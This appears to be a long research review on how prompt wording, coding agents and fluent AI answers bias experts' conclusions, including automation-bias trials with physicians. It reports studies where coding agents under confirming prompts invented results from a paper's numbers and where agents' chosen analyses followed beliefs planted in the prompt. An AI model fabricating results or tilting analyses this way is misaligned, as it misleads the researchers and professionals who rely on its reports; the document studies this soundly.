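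Statisticians have long known a version of this problem as p-hacking. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) defines it as tuning the choices in an analysis until a test reaches statistical significance. At the usual threshold, a test finds an effect in 5% of cases where none exists, so someone who tries enough versions of an analysis will eventually get a significant result. An analyst can do this without being dishonest, when each choice seems reasonable given the last result.

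### When models label the data

The best measurements of prompt selection come from social science, where researchers use models to label texts. A model might label each sentence in a party manifesto as economically left-wing or right-wing, and the researcher then tests whether one party's manifesto has more right-wing sentences than another's.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 such labelling tasks from published studies. They used 18 models, up to GPT-4o, with five to seven plausible prompts per task, and tested 2,361 hypotheses. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion drawn from the model's labels with the one drawn from human labels. They call any wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings "LLM hacking", whether or not the researcher intended it.

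Researchers who picked a reasonable combination at random would often reach a wrong conclusion by accident. The overall error rate was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, compared with 53% for labels assigned at random. GPT-4o's labels showed an effect in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. They missed 32% of the effects that the human labels showed, and reversed the direction of another 4%.

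Someone looking for a particular result would find it much more often than chance. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. With only the seven best models, this fell to 69.7%.

The seven best models gave a false effect about 27% of the time on average, and each ran at least five prompts. With 35 independent tries at that rate, a determined researcher would get a false effect almost every time. The actual success rate was 69.7%, which is still high but roughly what fewer than four independent tries would give. Because the tries were correlated, most of the extra ones added little.

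Some of this comes from switching models, so the figures overstate what rewording alone can do. Baumann and colleagues also count a conclusion as wrong whenever the results from the model's labels and the human labels fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. False effects were most common, at close to 70%, where the result from the human labels fell just short of significance. Better prompt-writing offers little protection, since giving the model worked examples or more detailed instructions accounted for less than 1% of the variation in errors that their analysis could explain. But that analysis compared styles of prompt, and two prompts in the same style can still lead to different conclusions.

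### When the model runs the whole analysis

An expert can also give the whole analysis to a coding agent, a model that writes and runs its own analysis code over many steps. A survey cited in *Inference after coding agents* (2026) found that 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used one. The expert may then write only one prompt, while the agent tries dozens of analyses and picks one to report.

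Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether a belief stated in the prompt is enough to influence which analysis an AI agent reports. They gave agents the same data and question, such as whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse it rigorously. The prompts differed only in a short paragraph that gave the agent a prior belief for or against the hypothesis. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses and then chose one of the 100 to report.

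The agents' conclusions followed their beliefs. On the immigration question, the two groups' estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.8 between human research teams with opposing views on immigration. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that there was no real relationship, the groups still differed by 0.8 points. The gap was close to zero in the first round, widened as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and widened again when they chose a final analysis. In one case, two agents got nearly the same negative estimate. The agent with the anti-immigration belief treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The other attributed it to differences between countries, then adjusted for them.

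A reader would have found little to object to in the final reports. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of them, and 31 of a sample of 40 passed with most of the human reviewers. The human reviewers often disagreed, so a pass is weak evidence that an analysis was sound. Neither side's reports failed the AI review significantly more often than the other's.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) also gave agents different personas and found that the share of runs supporting a hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the extreme personas, depending on the dataset. It is less clear that human analysts' results follow their beliefs. Miao and colleagues report that they do on immigration, but *Many AI Analysts* cites two earlier projects in which analysts' stated beliefs were not strongly associated with their results.

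Agents have less room to produce the answer an expert wanted when someone else has already fixed the analysis. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) had two agents rerun the code from published papers, with prompts that pushed them towards confirming the results. Compared with the ordinary prompt, one agent's accuracy barely changed (93.4% to 94.1%) and the other's rose from 62.1% to 74.1%. The serious exception was analyses that could not be completed. The agents correctly reported this under the ordinary prompt, but under the confirming prompt they invented results using numbers from the paper.

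### The warnings a model leaves out

The type of request also affects which warnings the expert gets. The models that Okumura tested mostly dropped their warnings about weak causal evidence when asked for practical advice. But the academic and advisory prompts in the appendix differ in statistical content, although Okumura describes it as identical. Each academic prompt stated a finding, such as a 40% fall in report-writing time after a firm adopted AI. Five of the six advisory prompts left the finding out, and one just asked where to start with AI agents. The drop in warnings therefore can't be attributed to the purpose of the question alone, because most of the advisory prompts also gave the models less evidence to warn about.

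The remaining advisory prompt did state its finding, and asked how the company should judge whether to adopt the tool. Of its 40 answers, 34 gave a specific warning, compared with 1 of 200 for the other five prompts. Unlike those prompts, it included the data and left the decision open, and the study can't separate the effects of these two differences. Some of the missing warnings still look like real failures. One prompt asked how to explain to a board that AI makes decision-making more efficient. This takes the causal claim for granted, yet none of the 40 answers raised a specific alternative explanation.

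Okumura's one-sentence request to reconsider brought most of the warnings back. Okumura named causation as the issue in that request, though not any particular flaw, and did not test a plain "think again". So an expert can get the warning by asking for it, but she may first have to suspect that she needs it.

### One question in four wordings

In an invented case, an analyst at a manufacturer suspects that one of its suppliers, Harrow Castings, will go out of business. She has four facts. Harrow has twice paid its own suppliers late, its finance director left in the spring, it has opened a second plant, and its bank has just renewed its loan. She could put any of these questions after the same four facts:

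| Type of question | Wording | What a direct answer would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded | Why will Harrow Castings fail within a year? | Reasons for failure, with the new plant as a sign of overspending |
| Neutral | How likely is Harrow Castings to be trading in a year, and why? | An estimate, with facts on both sides |
| Rival explanations | What could explain the late payments and the departure if the company is sound? | A temporary cash shortage while building the plant, a disputed invoice, a retirement |
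| Evidence | What evidence would most change the estimate, in either direction? | Payment records since the plant opened, the terms of the new loan, the latest accounts |

Even a good answer to the loaded question tells the analyst nothing about whether Harrow will fail, because she didn't ask that. The question about rival explanations has the opposite bias. A model can produce a plausible innocent explanation for almost anything, so she should treat the answer as a list of things to check. The evidence question is probably the most useful for a sceptical analyst, because it directs her to records she can read without relying on the model.

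### Fixing the wordings in advance

To keep herself from choosing the prompt by its answer, the analyst could follow five steps:

1. Write down her own view and how confident she is, before asking the model anything. Here she writes that Harrow has a 60% chance of failing.
2. Decide on the wordings, and how many times to use each, before seeing any answers. She writes four neutral versions of the question and plans to ask each one twice.
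3. Ask each time in a fresh conversation. Earlier questions and answers in a conversation are part of the prompt, so a second answer in the same one would build on the first.
4. Keep every answer, including refusals and answers that seem confused.
5. Report the spread of answers next to her original view.

Suppose the model's eight estimates of the chance of failure are 10%, 15%, 15%, 20%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 45%. The expert reports a median of 20%, a range of 10% to 45%, and her own starting figure of 60%. If she had reworded the question until the answer looked right, she might have reported only the 45%.

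The first two steps come from preregistration, in which researchers record their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect data. Schemmer and colleagues also had people write down their own answer first, to find out whether advice changed their decision. Using separate conversations follows the ordinary practice of keeping repeated measurements independent, which is why Okumura used a new session for each trial of the main comparison. Baumann and colleagues recommend the fourth step, documenting every combination of model and prompt.

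Thomas and colleagues tested a strict version of the second step. Ordinary preregistration works poorly with a model that is already available, because the researcher can try prompts before registering them. In their procedure, the researcher registers prompts and settings, then runs them on the next suitable model to be released. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, in two labelling tasks where they knew there was no effect. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, the effect disappeared on the next model in 73.9% of cases in one task and 72.7% in the other. In a run they preregistered themselves, six of seven false effects disappeared. The procedure detected real effects about as well as a second run on the same model did.

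Much of this may be chance, because they counted a shift of only 3 percentage points on 100 items as a false effect. In the second task, where the model judged which of two days of meals had fewer calories, 24% of all usable results reached that threshold. Combinations that had reached it on one model did so on the next 27% of the time, barely more often, as one would expect if most of the false effects were due to chance. Testing on a new model will remove chance effects, but it is less clear that it would stop a wording that pushes most models the same way, such as a loaded question.

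The average wait for a new model was about two weeks, which is too long for many professional decisions. An analyst could instead develop her prompts on one model and run them once on another, although nobody could be sure she hadn't already tried them there.

In *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024) measure how consistently a model labels text. They run the same prompt 30 times, then run automatically generated paraphrases of it, and score how far the labels agree. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, a score of about 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and they treat 0.8 as a rough sign of stability. With GPT-3.5, most tasks were stable when the prompt stayed the same. Several became unstable when the prompt was mildly paraphrased, including judging the tone of news articles and deciding whether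 a tweet was for or against Donald Trump. Sorting survey answers by topic also looked unstable, but mainly because the model had returned labels in the wrong format. The full set of tests cost about $158, and a 2% sample was enough to show the main pattern for most datasets.

Miao and colleagues ask where a reported result falls among all the results that someone could reasonably have reported. They use agents to generate many plausible analyses, and define the *m-value* as the probability that such an analysis would support a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. In the immigration project, 13.5% of the human analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the roughly 5% expected if researchers had picked their analyses at random from the generated set. *Inference after coding agents* describes a related method, which replays an agent on resampled data to detect whether it chose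 its analysis because of the result, and corrects the reported significance if it did.

These tests all involve labelling or analysing large datasets. They support the general idea of fixing prompts and keeping all the answers, but they don't show how much the five steps would improve a single judgement about a supplier or a patient. The spread of answers also depends on who writes the prompts. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) points out that comparing prompts identifies only the best of a limited, arbitrary set that reflects the researcher's own intuitions. An analyst who is sure that Harrow will fail may write four questions that seem neutral to her but all lean the same way.

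### Why agreement across wordings doesn't show truth

If every wording an analyst tries gives the same answer, her choice among them didn't affect it, but the answer can still be wrong. Barrie and colleagues likewise say that labels that score as highly stable on their measure may be consistently mistaken.

The range of answers from different prompts can also exclude the true value. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a Mistral model labelled texts by their stance on abortion. Its estimate of the share opposed ranged from 37.1% to 53.9% depending on the prompt, but the true share was 67.5%. A researcher who reported the results from every prompt would have disclosed the effect of wording but still underestimated how many texts opposed abortion.

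Finding that kind of error requires information from outside the model. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false effects to around 10%, compared with 30–38% when researchers used model labels without statistical correction. The corrections also reduced false effects, but they caused researchers to miss many more real ones.

The doctor whose patient had the sodium problem could follow all five steps and still blame the thiazide if she left the antidepressant out of every question.

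## Why do people believe confident answers that are wrong?

An expert who can't test an answer has to judge it by how it reads. That often works with a human adviser, because people tend to hesitate or say less when they are unsure. A model can explain a guess as smoothly as a fact, so the same cues can mislead.

Readers may take length, fluency or speed as signs of competence. They may also stay close to the first answer they see, or stop asking whether they know enough to answer. The evidence is much stronger for some of these mechanisms than for others.

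### Length, fluency and apparent confidence

When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, but users don't normally see these probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) treat the probability of the chosen answer as the model's confidence. They compare it with the reader's confidence, which is how likely she thinks the answer is to be right, judging only by its text. The difference between the two is the *calibration gap*. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well each kind of confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

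The 301 participants, recruited online, read answers to exam and trivia questions from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. On the exam questions, the model first picked an answer and then explained it in response to a second prompt. The explanation therefore supported the chosen answer even when the model had given that answer a low probability. Participants who read these standard explanations tended to overestimate how often the models were right.

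The choice of questions may explain part of the overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50–63% right. Participants who expected the models to do as well as usual would have overestimated their accuracy for that reason alone.

The evidence on length is more direct. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how much certainty they expressed. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When a person has a lot to say about a subject, that is some evidence that they know it, but a model can write at length about any subject. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's own confidence, both gaps narrowed. The models therefore had useful information about their uncertainty that their standard explanations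 left out.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of fluency, which would require comparing a polished answer with a clumsy one that makes the same claims at the same length.

Readers also seem to draw few conclusions from an AI system's refusals to answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that participants saw no more confidence in the definite answers of systems that sometimes refused than in those of systems that never did. The study had tested whether refusals work like a colleague's admissions of ignorance, which make her definite answers more believable.

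### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether having an answer available changes whether people answer at all. In five online experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline by leaving the answer blank or writing that they didn't know.

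The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text so that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always invent an answer. If the model were reliable, following its advice would be sensible, and it would be hard to count fewer "I don't know" answers as a loss.

In the first experiment (Study 1a), participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult the model. The model had failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored replies, and the rates were 44% and 3%. The later experiments also scored correctness and paid some participants for accuracy.

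| Study | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI (%) | Declined, with AI (%) | Correct, no AI (%) | Correct, with AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | no | 36 | 6 | – | – |
| 1b | no | 44 | 3 | – | – |
| 2 | no | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| 2 | yes | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| 3 | no | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| 3 | yes | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 4 | no | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| 4 | yes | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

Across the unpaid groups in Studies 2 to 4, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with AI.

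The extra errors replaced both "I don't know" answers and correct ones. In the unpaid groups of Study 3, wrong answers rose from 40.5% without AI to 87.8% with it. Of that 47-point increase, 30 points came from the fall in "I don't know" answers and 17 from the fall in correct answers. The adoption and resistance rates would leave out the 30 points, because they only count cases where the initial answer was right or wrong.

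Participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, average confidence was 29.6 and 27.6% of answers were correct, so average confidence roughly matched accuracy. With AI, average confidence was 75.9, but only 10.0% of answers were correct.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the confidence people need before they respond. Their data fit that explanation, but a large rise in confidence would also produce more answers, even if the confidence they needed stayed the same. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to compare equally confident people with and without AI and see whether those with AI are still more willing to answer. The researchers leave the mechanism open. People may trust the AI, they may find it easier to commit to an answer when one is already there, or the fluent text may make them feel less uncertain.

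### What paying for accuracy changed

In the paid groups, participants earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. Under these rules, participants should answer only when they think they are more likely to be right than wrong.

The payments had no significant effect on how often people declined in Study 2, which explained them once at the start. Study 3 repeated the payment rule with every question, and the share declining rose from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but they found no significant sign of this in any of the three studies.

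Payment made people more sceptical of the advice. In Study 3, those with access to the model consulted it on an average of 5.27 of the six questions when unpaid and 4.53 when paid, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. Accuracy without AI hardly changed, so the gain probably came from people ignoring bad advice more often.

Even so, the Study 3 figures imply that the paid participants lost an average of about 36 cents over six questions with AI, compared with about 3 cents without it.

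### What the film questions can't show about ordinary use

The researchers picked questions that their model would get wrong, so the drop from 27.5% to 9.2% doesn't estimate how AI affects accuracy in general. When they gave the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest but were often right on the others. Participants using one of those models might well have scored higher than people without AI.

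Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the result can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool was indeed unreliable, but the participants didn't know that. Someone whose usual chatbot is right about most things could reasonably expect this one to be right about a football shirt. The experiments are better evidence that people fail to notice when a model can't answer reliably than that they are foolish to consult one.

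It also remains untested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. If they do, many of the extra answers will be correct, and the harm will be limited to the questions the AI gets wrong. The researchers did not record whether participants who rejected the advice had looked the answer up elsewhere.

The scoring also has a small flaw. One of the 18 stored replies said that the turtle in the film *Momo* is green, which is correct according to the researchers' answer key. A participant who copied every reply would score about 6% or slightly more. The unpaid participants in Study 4, who saw a reply with every question, scored 7%, hardly better than copying.

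### Anchoring and speed

Anchoring is the tendency for a person's final judgement to stay close to the first answer or number they see. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research that found people usually take too little advice, moving only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards the adviser's. In that situation, their own estimate comes first and may be the anchor. The participants with AI could see the model's answer before they wrote their own, which may be one reason they followed it so closely.

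Study 4 comes closest to testing for anchoring, because it displayed the advice automatically instead of on request. Unpaid participants declined 1% of the time and got 7% right, compared with 2% and 11% in Study 3. But the two studies used different participants, and most people in Study 3 had asked for the advice anyway. A proper test would show the same wrong answer to some people before they commit to their own and to others afterwards.

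The evidence on speed is weaker still. People may take a quick reply as a sign of confidence, as they might with a colleague who answers without hesitating, but a model's response time also depends on the length of the reply and the load on the server. When Marcoccia and colleagues switched to stored replies, which removed the wait, the share declining with AI fell from 6% to 3%. The switch also removed failed requests, which alone could explain the fall.

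### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. The paper distinguishes this from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the problem, as when an accountant uses a calculator.

Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but the answer is five. Participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. On each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short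 explanation.

In the first experiment, people without the assistant got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they detected some errors, but not many.

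People with the assistant were also more confident in their answers (77.0% compared with 65.3%), although about half of its advice was wrong. Those for whom it had more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave count it as surrender whenever someone consulted the faulty assistant and gave its answer. Across the three experiments, this happened in 73.2% of the cases in which people consulted the assistant and it was wrong. That probably overstates how often people stopped thinking, because the assistant gave the wrong answer that comes to mind most easily, and people without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who already thought the ball cost ten cents, and then read the same answer from the assistant, has not given up a better judgement. The traditional measure of over-reliance has the same problem. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% without AI to 31.5%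 when the assistant was wrong is a better measure of the harm.

The assistant gave correct and wrong advice about equally often. Average accuracy with it was about 51%, still higher than without it, so here too the average doesn't show the harm from the wrong advice.

In the third experiment, some participants earned a payment for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice more often than participants who got neither payment nor feedback (42.3% compared with 20.0%), and they were more accurate on the puzzles where the advice was wrong (45.5% compared with 30.7%). But they were also more accurate on a puzzle without AI (64.2% compared with 42.4%). Wrong advice therefore still lowered their accuracy by about 19 points, compared with about 12 for the other group. The experiment can't separate the effects of payment and feedback because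 participants received both or neither.

These experiments measure what people did with the advice and provide less evidence about why. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like cues cause surrender.

### Do experts respond in the same way?

Nearly all of these participants were members of the public, and their tasks involved no professional knowledge. Steyvers and colleagues expected most of their participants to find the exam questions hard without help. Experts can compare an answer in their own field with what they already know, so they should catch some errors that lay readers would miss.

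There is some indirect evidence that more capable people are less likely to follow wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed wrong advice less often, but the second experiment found no such link. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of decisions in national security contexts, compared people's use of advice with their performance in a practice round. The best performers changed their answers about 20% of the time for an AI described as high-confidence and 16% for one described as low-confidence, while the weakest performers switched about equally often in both cases. Skill seems to have made people more selective, although these figures don't show how often the switches were mistakes.

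Experts can be misled too. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians gave up about a third of their correct answers after receiving wrong advice.

Experts also have more at stake than ten cents. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced over-reliance on automated aids. But participants in Shaw and Nave's experiment learned immediately whether they were right. A doctor may not find out for weeks, and a lawyer who settles a case may never know what a court would have decided.

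Habit could make experts more vulnerable than people trying a chatbot in a one-off experiment. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a paper about students, argues that repeatedly handing problems to AI can make doing so automatic. This is part of the paper's theory rather than a measured result, but it is plausible for a professional who uses a model every day and usually finds it right. Shaw and Nave also cite an observational study of colonoscopy that reported a risk of doctors becoming less skilled at working unaided after using AI.

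Many experts work under time pressure. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit did not make people more likely to follow wrong advice (72.3% followedo it, compared with 74.6% without a limit). But when the assistant was wrong, its frequent users solved only 12.1% of the puzzles under the limit, down from 20.4%. People in a hurry seem to have had more trouble finding the right answer, even when they didn't accept the wrong one. When the assistant was right, frequent users under the limit got 71.3% correct, compared with 32.6% on a puzzle that participants under the limit had to solve without AI. A busy expert therefore has a good reason to consult a model but is less likely to correct its mistakes.

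The results from lay people probably apply best when experts ask about something outside their speciality, as when a cardiologist asks about a rare skin disease. Experts are also more likely to consult a model when they don't know the answer, so they may be worse at judging the replies they read than their overall knowledge of the field suggests. A direct test would give the same specialists wrong answers inside and outside their field, and let them answer "I don't know". In a hospital, a doctor who doesn't know often orders another test or calls a dermatologist, but a cardiologist convinced by the model's answer may do neither.

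## What have trials found when professionals receive right and wrong advice?

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences led a trial that planted errors in the GPT-4o advice given to some physicians. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that, despite this training, physicians who received the errors did much worse than those who received sound advice.

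### A trial with planted errors

The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written case descriptions. For each patient they gave three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the diagnosis they thought most likely, and up to three next steps. They could use ordinary references and could choose to read a recommendation from GPT-4o. About 70% read one, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

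One trial randomly gave half its physicians access to GPT-4o's original recommendations, which were free of errors, and the other half access to versions with errors planted in three of the six cases. The registry entry, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and of a kind that trained doctors should be able to identify. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received.

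| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The two measures overlap a lot. Under the registered scoring rules, the best answer for the most likely diagnosis earned 18 points, while each plausible diagnosis or correct finding earned one point.

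These averages also cover all six cases, although the advice differed in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case that contained one. If the physicians who never consulted GPT-4o were unaffected, the drop among those who did was closer to 40 points.

### What planting errors can and cannot measure

Models tend to make errors on hard cases, which physicians often get wrong even without advice. If physicians score low on the cases where the model was wrong, the cause could be the difficulty of the cases, the influence of the advice, or both. In the Lahore trial, both groups diagnosed the same patients and physicians were randomly assigned to receive the errors or not, so the difference in scores is good evidence of the errors' effect.

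This result is poor evidence of how much harm GPT-4o would do in a clinic, because the researchers deliberately made the advice wrong in half of the cases. If advice were wrong in one case in twenty and physicians responded to each error as they did here, the average loss would be 1.4 points instead of 14. They might respond worse, since people who rarely see errors have less reason to look for them. The planted errors may also have been easier or harder to notice than a model's own errors.

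Another limit is that every physician in the trial had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether the group that received errors did worse than it would have done without AI. Part of the 14-point gap between that group and the one with good advice may be a benefit that the first group missed. In an earlier trial by Qazi's team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians who had only conventional references scored 42.6%, compared with 73.3% for the group with planted errors in the later trial. The two trials had different participants and may have used different cases, so the scores can't be compared directly, but they leave open the possibility that partly wrong advice was still better than none.

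The trial also does not provide an adoption rate or a resistance rate, because nobody recorded what the physicians thought before they saw the advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since run a trial of ways to reduce the loss, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

Wrong advice did even more damage in an older mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions came from a simulated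 classifier that gave a category without an argument, so an effect this large doesn't require fluent prose.

### When the advice is the model's own

Most trials compare professionals who can use a model with professionals who can't, without planting errors in the model's advice. Their results therefore show the net effect of whatever mix of right and wrong advice the model gave.

The best known of these trials found almost no effect. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All of them could use conventional resources such as Google and UpToDate, a medical reference service, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so GPT-4 may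 have slightly lowered scores or usefully raised them. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The gap between 76% and 92% does not show that the physicians ignored good advice, because some may never have received the answer that GPT-4 gave the researcher. The researcher entered the full case with a prompt that the team had refined over several attempts, while the physicians had no training in prompting and asked whatever they liked. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence against this explanation. In a later analysis of physicians' chat logs, no style of use was associated with higher scores, whether the physician pasted in the whole case or typed short searches. The 92% also comes from only three runs of the model, and the confidence interval for its lead over the physicians without AI was wide, from 2 to 30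 points.

A companion trial on treatment found a benefit with the same model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open questions about how to manage five patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (2.7 to 10.2). Barone and colleagues report that the GPT-4 group also took about two minutes longer per case. The extra time could mean that these physicians thought harder about each case or had more text to check.

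Trials since then have mostly reported larger gains. In Qazi's earlier trial, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025, 58 physicians in Pakistan completed up to six cases each. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4%, and those without it scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-5, on complex kidney cases. Three quarters of the 97 participants were kidney specialists. Participants without AI listed the correct diagnosis in their top three in 37.2% of cases, compared with 57.5% for those with AI.

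Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, used conversations instead of written cases. Thirteen family doctors in Spain questioned simulated patients by voice while an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. One author works for the company that makes the assistant, but the team has published its data and code.

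Better models are only one possible reason for the larger gains. Goh and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the references that physicians normally use. In the nephrology and Spanish trials, the doctors without AI had no outside help, which makes any aid look more useful than it would in ordinary practice. The Pakistani trial allowed conventional references in both groups, but its physicians scored 42.6% without AI, compared with 74% for the American physicians. The scoring scales were similar, though not identical, so the Pakistani physicians probably had far more room to improve.

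Training might also help, but the Pakistani trial did not test this. It trained all the physicians before splitting them into two groups, so its result shows what GPT-4o added for trained physicians. Bentegeac and colleagues cite that result as support for the view that preparing users makes a difference, but testing the effect of training would require an untrained group with the same access to GPT-4o. In the later trial, planted errors lowered scores despite the same kind of training.

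### Correct advice that experts turned down

The nephrology trial also recorded physicians' diagnoses before they saw GPT-5's suggestion. In 178 cases, the physician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The physician ended up with the correct diagnosis in 85 of these cases, an adoption rate of 47.8%. In the other 93, the physician's final list omitted the correct diagnosis even though GPT-5 had suggested it.

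Losses were far rarer, with only one of 69 initially correct answers becoming incorrect after a wrong suggestion. The 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 was also right and there was nothing to resist, so 68 out of 69 would overstate the resistance rate. If GPT-5 was wrong on these cases as often as on the whole test, about 23% of the time, it gave bad advice in about 16 of them, and the resistance rate was about 94%.

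The scoring may partly explain the high figure. The main results count a case as correct if any of three listed diagnoses is right, so a physician can add a wrong suggestion to the list and still be scored as correct if her own right answer stays on it. A wrong suggestion matters more in a treatment decision, because treating a patient for the wrong disease may harm them.

The AI group's first answers were right only 25.4% of the time, about 12 points below the group without AI. Chance differences between the groups or their cases could explain this, or people may put less work into a first answer when they know help is coming. Either way, the 20-point difference between the groups is a safer measure of the benefit than the 32-point rise within the AI group.

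The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues adopted more of the corrections than these specialists did, and also gave up more of their own correct answers. The two studies differ in specialty, model and scoring, so comparing them can't establish whether one trait, such as general willingness to take advice, explains both differences.

Professionals can lose all the benefit of an accurate system by relying on it too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, summarises a randomised study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI system, which did not produce written advice, outperformed 78% of the radiologists on one standard measure of accuracy and 90% on another. Yet the radiologists were no more accurate on average with its help, and the researchers attributed this to the radiologists giving its output too little weight. They also found that the radiologists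 performed worse when the system's predictions were uncertain.

A physician who rejects a correct suggestion may be acting reasonably, since she doesn't know it is correct and GPT-5 was wrong on almost a quarter of the nephrology test. Bentegeac and colleagues point to interviews in which physicians said they filter a model's output through their own reasoning, as most professional guidance would ask them to. This protects their correct answers, as the trial shows, but it also makes advice least persuasive to physicians whose reasoning is already wrong.

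### How often would the expert have made the same mistake?

In the trial by Cusacovich and colleagues, the assistant generated suggestions in every consultation, but doctors saw them only in the assisted ones, so the researchers could separate the assistant's influence from coincidental agreement. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis first in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not.

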